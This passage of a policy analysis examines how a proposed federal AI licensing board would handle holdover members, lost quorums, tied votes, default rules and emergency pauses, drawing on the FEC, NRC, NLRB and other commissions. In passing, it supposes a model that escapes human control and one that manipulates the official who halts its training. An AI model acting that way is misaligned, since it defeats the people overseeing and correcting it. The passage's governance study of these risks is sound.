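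Congress extended holdover rules to more commissions in 1960. The Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, which wanted a uniform rule for five agencies, reported that members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and two other commissions could already stay on. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later explained that Congress made the change because commissions' work was being held up between the end of one member's term and the confirmation of the next.

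Congress can also add a holdover rule after a board has begun work. The Office of Legal Counsel (1994), which advises the executive branch on the law, considered a rule that let members of the Sentencing Commission stay on until the end of the next session of Congress. It concluded that the rule could apply to members already in office without violating the Constitution's requirements for appointments.

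### Whether holdover rules keep seats filled

*No vacancy* (Madonna and Ostrander, 2016) compared major regulatory commissions with and without holdover rules and found that these rules reduce vacancies. The Senate also confirmed nominees faster for commissions with holdover rules.

The faster confirmations are surprising, since a holdover makes filling the seat less urgent. One possible explanation is that senators who want to weaken an agency gain little by blocking a nominee if the old member stays anyway. Faster confirmation doesn't mean that presidents nominate sooner, and a president who likes the old member has little reason to hurry.

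The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has had some very long holdovers.

| Member | Term ended | Left office | Time as a holdover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen Weintraub | April 2007 | January 2025 | 17 years 9 months |
| Steven Walther | April 2009 | January 2022 | 12 years 9 months |
| Matthew Petersen | April 2011 | August 2019 | 8 years 4 months |
| Caroline Hunter | April 2013 | July 2020 | 7 years 2 months |
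| James Trainor | April 2023 | October 2025 | 2 years 5 months |

The Senate confirmed Walther to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in June 2008 for a term with ten months left. *Federal Election Commission* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) listed him as still serving after his term had expired, and two full terms eventually passed without an appointment to his seat. FEC members may now serve only one term, so letting them stay indefinitely after it expires also undermines the ban on reappointment.

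In early 2019, all four remaining FEC members were holdovers. Under the NRC's rule, the commission would have had no members, unless that prospect had led the president and the Senate to fill seats sooner.

Even an unlimited holdover rule can't make members stay. The FEC needs four votes for most decisions, and it lost the ability to make them when Petersen resigned in 2019, when Hunter resigned in 2020 and when Allen Dickerson left at the end of his term in April 2025. A year later, in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, Broussard (2026), whose own term had ended in April 2023, urged the White House and the Senate to act on two nominees.

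Members of the Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections, may also stay until their successors arrive. But all four seats were empty from December 2011 to January 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026). They emptied again in July 2026, when the White House forced out the last three members, citing *Slaughter* as its authority.

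### Who gains from waiting

An unlimited holdover rule lets politicians keep a member they like by doing nothing. When presidents could not easily dismiss members, a president could keep an ally by nominating nobody, and senators could keep an opponent of the president by refusing to vote on a successor.

Since *Slaughter*, the rule mainly helps the president, who can keep the holdovers he likes and dismiss the others. An ally whose term on the example board ended in June 2029 could stay until the president left office in January 2033, more than three and a half years later. She would not need another Senate vote, and the Senate could not make the president nominate anyone.

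This would also weaken one of the Senate's remaining checks on a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Senate could limit an agency's ability to act by refusing to confirm nominees until too few members remain for a quorum. But that won't work if members whose terms have expired can stay indefinitely.

A holdover is also more dependent on politicians than a member in mid-term. Even if the president can't dismiss her, he can end her service by nominating someone the Senate will accept. Leaver's formula can be used to estimate the effect roughly. For a member who expects to be replaced at any moment, T is close to zero, and with a discount rate of 5 per cent the weight on reputation is 20, compared with 2.9 at the start of a five-year term. Some holdovers can expect to stay for years, as Walther did, but only as long as the president and the Senate don't replace them.

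Long holdovers also disrupt the schedule of appointments. The FEC's terms are staggered so that two end every other year, yet the Senate confirmed three new members, half the commission, in December 2020. At the FEC, as on the example board, a term's dates stay fixed while a holdover occupies the seat, so the successor gets a shorter term.

### Protection from dismissal after a term ends

Before *Slaughter*, courts disagreed about whether for-cause protection continued after a term expired. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* (2026) counts 33 federal boards with full-time, Senate-confirmed members, 16 of which had a removal clause. The usual wording protects a "member" or "commissioner" without specifying whether this includes a holdover.

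In *Swan v. Clinton* (1996), a federal appeals court ruled that President Clinton could dismiss a holdover from the National Credit Union Administration's board without cause, even if members still serving their terms were protected from such dismissal. A district court reached the opposite result for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Edward Felten's term had ended in January 2025, and the law allowed him to stay for up to one more year. The court ordered that the president could remove him only for cause until that year ended or the Senate confirmed a successor.

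The disagreement matters little for a board that grants licences, because under *Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss its members even during their terms. It could still matter for an AI board that only gives advice, since Congress may be able to protect that board's members from dismissal. The law creating such a board should state whether the protection continues when members stay on after their terms expire.

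### The example board under three rules

Suppose a new president takes office in January 2029, when earlier presidents' appointees hold all five seats on the example board. Terms end in June 2029, 2030 and 2031, and each successor arrives nine months after the term ends. No other member leaves.

| Date | No holdover | One-year limit | Unlimited holdover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2030 | 4 earlier appointees, 0 new | 5 earlier, 0 new | 5 earlier, 0 new |
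| 1 January 2031 | 3 earlier, 1 new | 4 earlier, 1 new | 4 earlier, 1 new |
| 1 January 2032 | 2 earlier, 2 new | 3 earlier, 2 new | 3 earlier, 2 new |
| 1 April 2032 | 2 earlier, 3 new | 2 earlier, 3 new | 2 earlier, 3 new |

Either holdover rule keeps all five seats filled, while the board without one averages 4.25 members from July 2029 to June 2032. The new president's appointees become a majority in spring 2032 under all three rules. The rules differ mainly in the nine months before that, when earlier appointees have a 3–2 majority if members can hold over, but the board is evenly split if they can't.

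The one-year limit matters when a delay lasts longer than a year. Suppose the three delays all affect the seat that opens in June 2029, because the Senate spends nine months on each of two failed nominees and nine more confirming a third. The seat is empty for 27 months without a holdover rule and for 15 months with a one-year limit. With an unlimited holdover it is never empty, but the old member serves almost half of another term.

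The party balance determines who would want such a delay. If the president has two allies and three opponents on the board, and one of the opponents' terms has expired, senators from the opposing party can keep the 3–2 majority by blocking a successor. This works only as long as the president does not dismiss the holdover. Without a holdover rule, blocking the successor would leave the board split 2–2. If the expired seat belongs to an ally, the president has no reason to hurry to replace her when holdovers can stay indefinitely, but under the one-year limit he risks losing her vote in June 2030.

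A president who opposes licensing might nominate nobody. With no holdover rule, the example board would drop to two members in July 2031 and lose its quorum. A one-year limit on holdovers would delay this until July 2032. With unlimited holdovers the board could keep working, but by that date four of its five members would be holdovers whom the president could dismiss at any time.

### Conditions on holding over

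Congress could require a holdover member to leave once a nominee for the seat has waited a set time for a Senate vote. Suppose the limit is 180 days, the term of a member who opposes the president ends on 30 June 2029, and the president nominates a successor the next day. If the Senate has not voted by 28 December, the member must leave. Senators could no longer preserve that member's vote by stalling, but the president could nominate someone unacceptable just to empty the seat. More seriously, the time limit never starts if the president nominates nobody, so a member allied with the president could stay indefinitely.

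The law for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission instead puts pressure on the president to nominate a successor. Commissioners may stay past their terms for no more than 60 days while Congress is in session unless the president has nominated someone for the seat. Even then, they must leave when that session of the Senate ends. On the example board, a member whose term ended in June could normally stay until about the end of the year if there was a nominee. If confirmation took nine months, the seat would be empty for about three months instead of nine.

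At the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a member may stay after their term ends only if the board would otherwise lose its quorum. This prevents long holdovers on a nearly full board, but it would work badly with a party limit based on the members in office. If the only members left were three of the president's allies and one's term ended, she could stay to preserve the quorum, and the president would not have to appoint anyone from outside his party.

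For an AI board, a one-year limit on holdovers would cover a typical confirmation delay. Because the example board's terms end a year apart, the limit would also prevent it from having more than one holdover at a time. Congress could also require a holdover to leave after 90 days without a nominee, so that a president could not keep an ally for the whole year by doing nothing. The law should count all days without a nominee toward the 90, because otherwise the president could submit a name, withdraw it and restart the count.

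## Quorums, tied votes and what happens to a licence when the board cannot act

Holdover rules make it less likely that a board will have too few members to act, but they can't prevent it, and a board with every seat filled may still split evenly. A board has lost its quorum when it has fewer members than the law requires for a valid decision. The example board has a quorum of three, so two members can't license a training run even if they agree. A board is in deadlock when enough members vote but neither side gets the votes it needs, as when four members of the example board split 2–2.

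Only the president and the Senate can restore a quorum, by filling seats, but the members of a deadlocked board can break the tie themselves, for example by adding conditions to a licence until one of them changes their vote.

Recusals can cause a deadlock even on a full board. In 2010 the Department of Energy tried to withdraw its application to build a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and a licensing board of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to let it. One of the NRC's five commissioners recused himself from the review. After more than 14 months, the other four announced in September 2011 that they were evenly divided, so the refusal stood. But they told the licensing board to wind up the case because money was running out. An AI board that included former developers would sometimes have only four votes because a member had recused himself or herself.

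### How few votes can license a training run

When only three members of the example board are in office, two votes are enough to license a training run, because three members make a quorum and a majority of those voting decides. On a full board, the same two members would lose 3–2 if the others voted against the licence. If the law counts abstaining members toward the quorum, a single vote could be enough on a three-member board if the other two abstained.

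Congress could instead require either a majority of all seats or four votes out of five. The table shows how many votes a licence would need under each rule if nobody abstains.

| Rule | Five members in office | Four members | Three members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of those voting | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Majority of all seats | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Four of five seats | 4 | 4 | Impossible |

A higher voting threshold blocks more dangerous training runs but also more safe ones. The next table shows the chance that the board approves each kind of run if each member independently votes for a safe run 80 per cent of the time and for a dangerous one 30 per cent of the time. Both percentages are guesses.

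| Rule | Five members | Four members | Three members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of those voting | Safe 94%, dangerous 16% | Safe 82%, dangerous 8% | Safe 90%, dangerous 22% |
| Majority of all seats | Safe 94%, dangerous 16% | Safe 82%, dangerous 8% | Safe 51%, dangerous 3% |
| Four of five seats | Safe 74%, dangerous 3% | Safe 41%, dangerous 1% | None |

The first two rules differ only when the board is down to three members. Requiring a majority of those voting then approves more than a fifth of dangerous runs, while requiring a majority of all seats approves very few but rejects about half of the safe ones. Developers can reapply with better evidence, so rejecting a safe run does less harm than it appears to. But the stricter rule also protects less than these rates suggest, because members who share a blind spot will make the same mistake.

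Some boards set themselves a higher voting threshold by custom. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between employers and unions, doesn't overrule its precedents without three votes. Mondaq's *Senate Confirms Macy + Prouty To Labor Board* (2026) reports that the two Republicans on what was then a three-member board followed this practice and left contested precedents from the Biden years alone. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican, who could supply the third vote. A majority of members can abandon a custom at any time, which is a reason to put the number of votes in the statute.

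### Supermajorities for decisions that are hard to reverse

Hastings-Woodhouse would keep simple majorities for decisions the board can easily reverse. She would require a supermajority for restarting a paused run and at every checkpoint in a model's development, including those before pre-training and before internal use.

It makes sense to accept a good many wrong refusals to avoid one wrong approval. A developer whose run is wrongly refused loses time and money, but the board can approve the run next month. If the board wrongly approves a run and the model escapes human control, the board cannot undo the harm with a later vote.

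Opponents can reply that delay may also do irreversible harm. A small company may go bankrupt while it waits, and a rival state may take a lead that the United States can't close. This objection is strongest for the vote before pre-training, since the board will vote again before anyone uses the model. Hastings-Woodhouse answers that a sufficiently powerful model could become dangerous during training. This is more plausible for a run far larger than any before it than for one of a familiar scale, so the law could require three votes to start an ordinary run and four to start a much larger one.

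The law also has to specify whether the supermajority is two-thirds of those voting or of all five seats, and which motion needs it. On a three-member board, two-thirds of those voting is two votes, the same as an ordinary majority, so the rule would give no extra protection when the board was weakest. Two-thirds of all five seats means four votes. Two members could keep a run paused if restarting it took four votes, or end the pause if extending it took four.

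### How often the board would lose its quorum

If each seat is empty for a share p of the time, independently of the others, the chance that exactly k of the five seats are empty is

C(5, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ,

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k seats out of five. The example board loses its quorum when three, four or five seats are empty. With p at 20 per cent, the three chances are 5.1, 0.6 and 0.03 per cent, or 5.8 per cent in total.

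| Share of time each seat is empty | Fewer than three members | Fewer than four members |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.7% | 16.5% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 26.3% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 66.3% |

The last column shows how often a four-vote rule would make approval impossible. At 20 per cent, that is more than a quarter of the time.

Real boards will lack a quorum more often than these figures suggest, because seats don't become empty independently. A president who dismisses one opponent has the same reason to dismiss the next. Suppose three-quarters of the time is calm, with each seat empty 10 per cent of the time, and the rest is turbulent, with each seat empty half the time. Each seat is still empty 20 per cent of the time on average, but the board lacks a quorum about 13 per cent of the time.

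Pairing nominees has a similar effect, because the first seat of a pair stays empty until the second nominee is ready. If two of the five seats are always empty or filled together and the other three are independent, a 20 per cent vacancy rate leaves the board without a quorum 10.4 per cent of the time. At the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a Republican and a Democrat left in mid-2025. Winslow's *FCC Nominee Thumann Severs to Testify in Senate Sept. 17* reports that President Trump nominated a Republican for one seat in August 2026 and nobody for the other. Democrats boycotted the committee vote on her because no Democrat had been nominated alongside her. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, replied that nothing requires the president to nominate in pairs, according to TV Tech's *Senate Commerce Committee Approves Thumann Severs for FCC Commissioner*.

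In June 2025, Christopher Hanson's dismissal and the end of David Wright's term left the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with three commissioners, the minimum for a quorum. Annie Caputo announced her resignation on 29 July, a day after the Senate confirmed Wright for another term, but according to Exchange Monitor she stayed until he had taken the oath. If she had left at once, the two remaining commissioners could not have voted on a licence.

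Early departures have become normal at the NRC. *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026) counts ten departures since 2010, eight of them by commissioners who left before their terms ended. Seven of those eight resigned, and the other was Hanson. That share is far above the 22 per cent that Hauge and colleagues found on state utility commissions, so an AI board modelled on the NRC should expect more unplanned vacancies than the utility figures imply.

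### Boards that lost their quorum or their majority

The NLRB has five seats and a quorum of three, but its statute lets the board delegate its powers to a group of three or more members, which has a quorum of two. At the end of 2007 the board had four members and expected to lose two within days. It delegated all its powers to a group of three, one of whom left on 31 December. The other two carried on for 27 months and decided almost 600 cases. Fisher Phillips' *Supreme Court Rules That Two-Member NLRB Did Not Have Authority To Act* identifies them as a Democrat and a Republican.

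In *New Process Steel, L. P. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the two remaining members of a three-member group could not exercise the board's powers. The majority held that the group had to keep three members, since otherwise the board could avoid the quorum rule for ever by putting someone in the group one minute before her term expired. The majority also pointed out that Congress had raised the quorum from two to three in 1947, and could have left it at two if it wanted two members to run the board. The dissenters thought Congress would have wanted the board to keep working when seats were empty.

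The NLRB then had to reconsider nearly a hundred cases that were still in litigation. It faced the same problem after *Noel Canning* in 2014, because three of its recess appointments were invalid and it had lacked a quorum without them. An AI developer might begin a billion-dollar project in reliance on a licence, which nobody had done with these labour rulings. If a court later found that the board had lacked a quorum when it granted the licence, the developer could lose its permission halfway through a training run.

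The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) lost its quorum in February 2017. Two of its five seats were already empty when Trump replaced Norman Bay as chair and Bay resigned from the commission, leaving two members. One of them left in June, and two new members restored the quorum in August. In its last two days with a quorum, the commission approved several gas pipelines, including Rover, which runs from Ohio to Michigan. NEXUS, a competitor planned for much the same route, was not approved until 25 August, so the vacancies gave Rover a head start of nearly seven months.

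The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees who say their agency wrongly dismissed or disciplined them, had the longest gap. It has three seats and a quorum of two. From January 2017 it had one member, Mark Robbins, who kept reviewing cases but could not decide them alone. He left at the end of February 2019, and the board had no members for the next three years. When two new members took office in March 2022, 3,793 cases were waiting. The board's administrative judges had kept deciding cases at the first stage, and an employee who lost there could go straight to a federal court, but an agency that lost could appeal to the empty board and keep the case open for years.

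The Federal Election Commission (FEC), with its six seats and four-vote rule, has suffered from both problems. It had fewer than four members in the first half of 2008, from September 2019 to early June 2020, and from July to December 2020. Sebold's *The Toothless Tiger* reports that 446 matters were waiting at the end of the last gap. In 35 of them, the five-year limit for bringing an enforcement case was close to expiring, so some of the accused could escape enforcement because the FEC had too few members to vote.

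In her summary, Sebold describes the commission as effectively closed from 2017 through 2020, but it had a quorum until the end of August 2019. Her count of 486 days without a quorum over about 18 years is also too low. Based on the dates when members left and took office, the two gaps in 2019 and 2020 alone total around 440 days.

Her account of deadlock is more useful for an AI board. When the FEC splits 3–3 on whether to investigate, the case closes by default, with the same practical effect as a finding of no violation. The complainant can then challenge the dismissal in court. An investigation needs four votes, which is a bare majority of six members but every vote when only four can take part, so each vacancy or recusal makes action harder. Sebold found that members agreed less often when fewer were in office, but more often when more were Republicans.

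### Boards without a quorum since 2025

The dismissals of 2025 disabled several boards at the same time. The NLRB already had two empty seats when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January, so her dismissal alone ended its quorum (Bureaucracy Times, *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off*, 2026). Apart from a short period when a court reinstated her, the board could not decide cases until the Senate confirmed two members in December. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission lacked a quorum from January to October, and the Merit Systems Protection Board from April to October. The FEC also lost its quorum in April.

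Other agencies kept working with even fewer members because their quorum shrinks with their membership. The Federal Trade Commission's own rules require only a majority of the members in office. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rules let two members act when only two are in office. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission has no fixed quorum, so its chair could run it alone in late 2026. Such rules keep an agency open, but they can also leave a five-member commission under a single administrator, a structure Congress chose not to create.

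The NRC has five commissioners again, and all of them took part in a meeting on 7 August 2026 (NRC, *Affirmation Session*, 2026). Ho Nieh, the chair, David Wright and Douglas Weaver are Republicans, and Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano are Democrats (Nuclear News, *The NRC is back to five commissioners*, 2026). Weaver took the oath for his current term, which ends in June 2031 (NRC, 2026), on 5 June, more than three weeks before his first term ended. Prompt action by the Senate can therefore avoid a gap between terms.

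The next two NRC terms to end are Crowell's in June 2027 and Marzano's in June 2028. If Trump nominates nobody for those seats, three Republicans will remain. They will form a quorum, and two of them will be able to approve a reactor.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), the other model for Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, has only one of its five seats filled. A confirmation in July 2024 restored its quorum, as Exchange Monitor reported at the time, but the board lost it again early in 2025 when Joyce Connery retired. Thomas Summers left that October when his term ended. The board's holdover rule could not keep him because it applies only while there is a quorum to preserve (Exchange Monitor, *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38*).

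Summers's departure from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) left Patricia Lee as acting chair, with a term that ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). When Summers left, Trump had not nominated anyone to the board since returning to office. The campaign site nuclear-news, in *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), reported that Lee was still the only member in August 2026 and that the board could not issue formal recommendations.

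The board's staff have kept working, and were still assessing safety at the plutonium plant at Los Alamos in late 2025 (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). But the board's chair told Congress in the summer of 2026 that the Department of Energy had denied the board unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*). There is no proof that the department would have been more open with a full board, but a formal recommendation is the board's main way to force a public answer from the department, and one member can't issue it.

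### Default rules for an undecided application

A default rule settles what happens to a licence application when the board can't decide it, and the choice of rule determines who benefits from keeping seats empty.

| Result if the board does not decide | Who gains from an empty board |
|---|---|
| The application fails | Opponents of AI training, and developers that already have their licences |
| The licence takes effect after a deadline | Developers with applications pending |
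| The staff decide | Whoever directs the staff, usually the chair and through the chair the president |
| A court decides | Whichever side expects judges to be more favourable than the board |

If the law simply requires a licence for training, an application fails when the board cannot act. A president who opposed AI development could then stop new training by nominating nobody. The effect would be much like the pause in the Sanders bill, except that issuing safety rules would not end it. A president who favoured development would have to keep the board staffed.

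A deadline reverses these incentives. Electricity companies file changes to their rates with FERC, and a change takes effect after 60 days unless the commission acts. In October 2021 the commissioners split 2–2 over a new electricity market in the Southeast, and it went ahead by default. Under the same rule, an AI developer with a weak safety case would have a strong reason to apply when the board was short of members. It might also lobby senators to block a sceptical nominee, since it could get a licence without persuading anyone on the board.

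Approval by default also makes decisions harder to challenge. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that it could not review a rate that had taken effect because of a 2–2 tie, since FERC had issued no order. Congress changed the law two years later. If FERC fails to act because of a tie or a lost quorum, courts may now treat that as an order accepting the rate, and each commissioner must explain their view in writing. An AI law with a deadline should include both provisions, although a board with no members could not provide explanations.

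Congress can't simply send applications to federal judges as a neutral substitute for the board. In 1930 the Supreme Court refused to review a lower court's decision on a radio licence because Congress had given that court an administrator's task, deciding afresh whether the licence served the public. Congress could let the government sue to stop a particular training run, as in Anthropic's proposal, or let a developer challenge a refusal. In either case the judge would need a record of evidence and a legal standard to apply. Courts also take time, so the law would still need a rule for the months before judgment.

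A tie and a lost quorum need not have the same default. When four members split 2–2, two people have read the safety case and found it unconvincing, which is a good reason for the application to fail. If an application also fails whenever the board lacks a quorum, a strong one can be lost for reasons unrelated to its evidence. It would be better in that case for a named official to issue a provisional licence, as could also happen in a new board's first months, provided the licence was short and the official could refuse it.

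Training runs already under way need their own rule. The Administrative Procedure Act generally keeps a licence for a continuing activity in force while the agency considers a timely application to renew it. That would let a developer finish a stage it had permission for. It probably wouldn't help a developer that had finished pre-training and needed a new approval to use the model, because using the model is a different activity. The AI law should let that developer store the finished weights securely and keep testing them under the old conditions, but forbid it to give the model new access or more computing power.

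### Four votes under a three-seat party limit

No party may hold more than three seats on the example board, so under a four-vote rule the president's party always needs at least one vote from outside it to approve a training run.

Under the board's ordinary rules, a president can dismiss the two minority members and leave three allies to grant every licence. A four-vote rule removes the benefit of doing this, because the three allies can't approve anything until the president nominates someone from outside his party and the Senate confirms that person.

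A four-vote rule protects the public from a compliant board that approves too much, but it does not protect developers from a president who wants to block training. He can prevent every approval by dismissing any two members of a full board, and he needs no replacements. He could do so to hurt a particular company, since its rivals might already have their licences.

This result also depends on the default rule. If licences took effect automatically after a deadline, dismissing the minority members would leave three allies without the four votes needed for any decision, and every application would be approved. If refusing a licence took only three votes, the allies could still refuse those they disliked. Congress should not combine a four-vote rule with approval by default.

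Even with the right default, the fourth vote may come from an independent who agrees with the president or a minority member who fears dismissal. The two Democrats on the NRC have said they could lose their jobs over safety decisions, according to E&E News' *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions*. The four-vote rule also gives any two members of a full board a veto, which they could use to extract concessions on unrelated subjects. At the FEC, three members can block action, and they often have. Reserving the rule for the few decisions that are hardest to reverse would limit these problems.

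### Delegation to staff

A board can prepare for a lost quorum by delegating some decisions in advance. On 3 February 2017, its last day with a quorum, FERC authorised its staff to extend some deadlines, approve uncontested settlements and accept rate changes while preserving customers' right to refunds. Routine work could continue, but disputed decisions, such as whether to approve a contested pipeline, had to wait until the commission had a quorum again.

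The same division could work for AI. Staff could approve a repeat of an earlier run with the same safeguards, or a small change to a reporting schedule. The first run at a new scale should wait for the board.

Congress would have to authorise the delegation clearly, and the board would have to make it while it still had a quorum. It is less certain that staff keep delegated powers after the quorum is gone. In 2009 the federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that an agent's authority lapses when the body that granted it can no longer act. *New Process Steel* did not disturb earlier delegations to staff, and in 2015 the same appeals court allowed the NLRB's regional directors to run union elections without a quorum. But the court relied partly on deference to the NLRB's reading of its own statute, a kind of deference the Supreme Court ended in 2024. An AI law should state expressly which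 delegations survive the loss of a quorum.

The Constitution also limits who can act in the board's place. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges whom the Senate had not confirmed could not make decisions that no superior in the executive branch could review. A staff director who licensed training runs while the board lacked a quorum would be in a similar position, because no superior could reverse her. Congress could avoid the problem by giving the fallback power, or at least the review of staff decisions, to an official whom the Senate has confirmed.

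Delegation also works only if the staff are still there, and the political change that empties a board may shrink its staff at the same time. Geiger reports that the NRC lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 employees in 2025, including many of its most senior technical experts.

### Emergency pauses without a board

Pausing a training run needs its own rules because waiting for a board vote can be dangerous. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the contact who halts a run at a technical worker's request would stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior officials. She accepts that someone might use the power to pause for sabotage, but expects that requiring senior approval after the first hour would reduce the risk. The board would eventually decide whether to resume training or extend the pause.

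Without a quorum, nobody could make the final decision on a pause. If a pause lapsed unless the board confirmed it, a dangerous run would restart because of a vacancy. If it lasted until the board lifted it, one official could shut a developer down for as long as the seats stayed empty. A four-vote rule for restarts would make such a shutdown more likely, since a board with three members would have a quorum but could not end a pause.

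The law could let one official order a pause of up to 30 days without a vote. If the board then had too few members to decide, the government would have to show a federal court why the danger continued, and training would stay stopped until the court ruled. A judge is better placed to rule on a pause than to grant a licence, because the government would be making a specific claim about one training run. If the alarm was false, the developer would lose a month or more of computing time, which would be expensive, but it could recover from the loss.

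Someone must also have the power to order the pause. At the NRC, the chair has it, but a board can go years without a chair. The Merit Systems Protection Board, for example, had no members at all for three years. An AI law should therefore name a Senate-confirmed official outside the board who can stop a training run when the chair's seat is empty.
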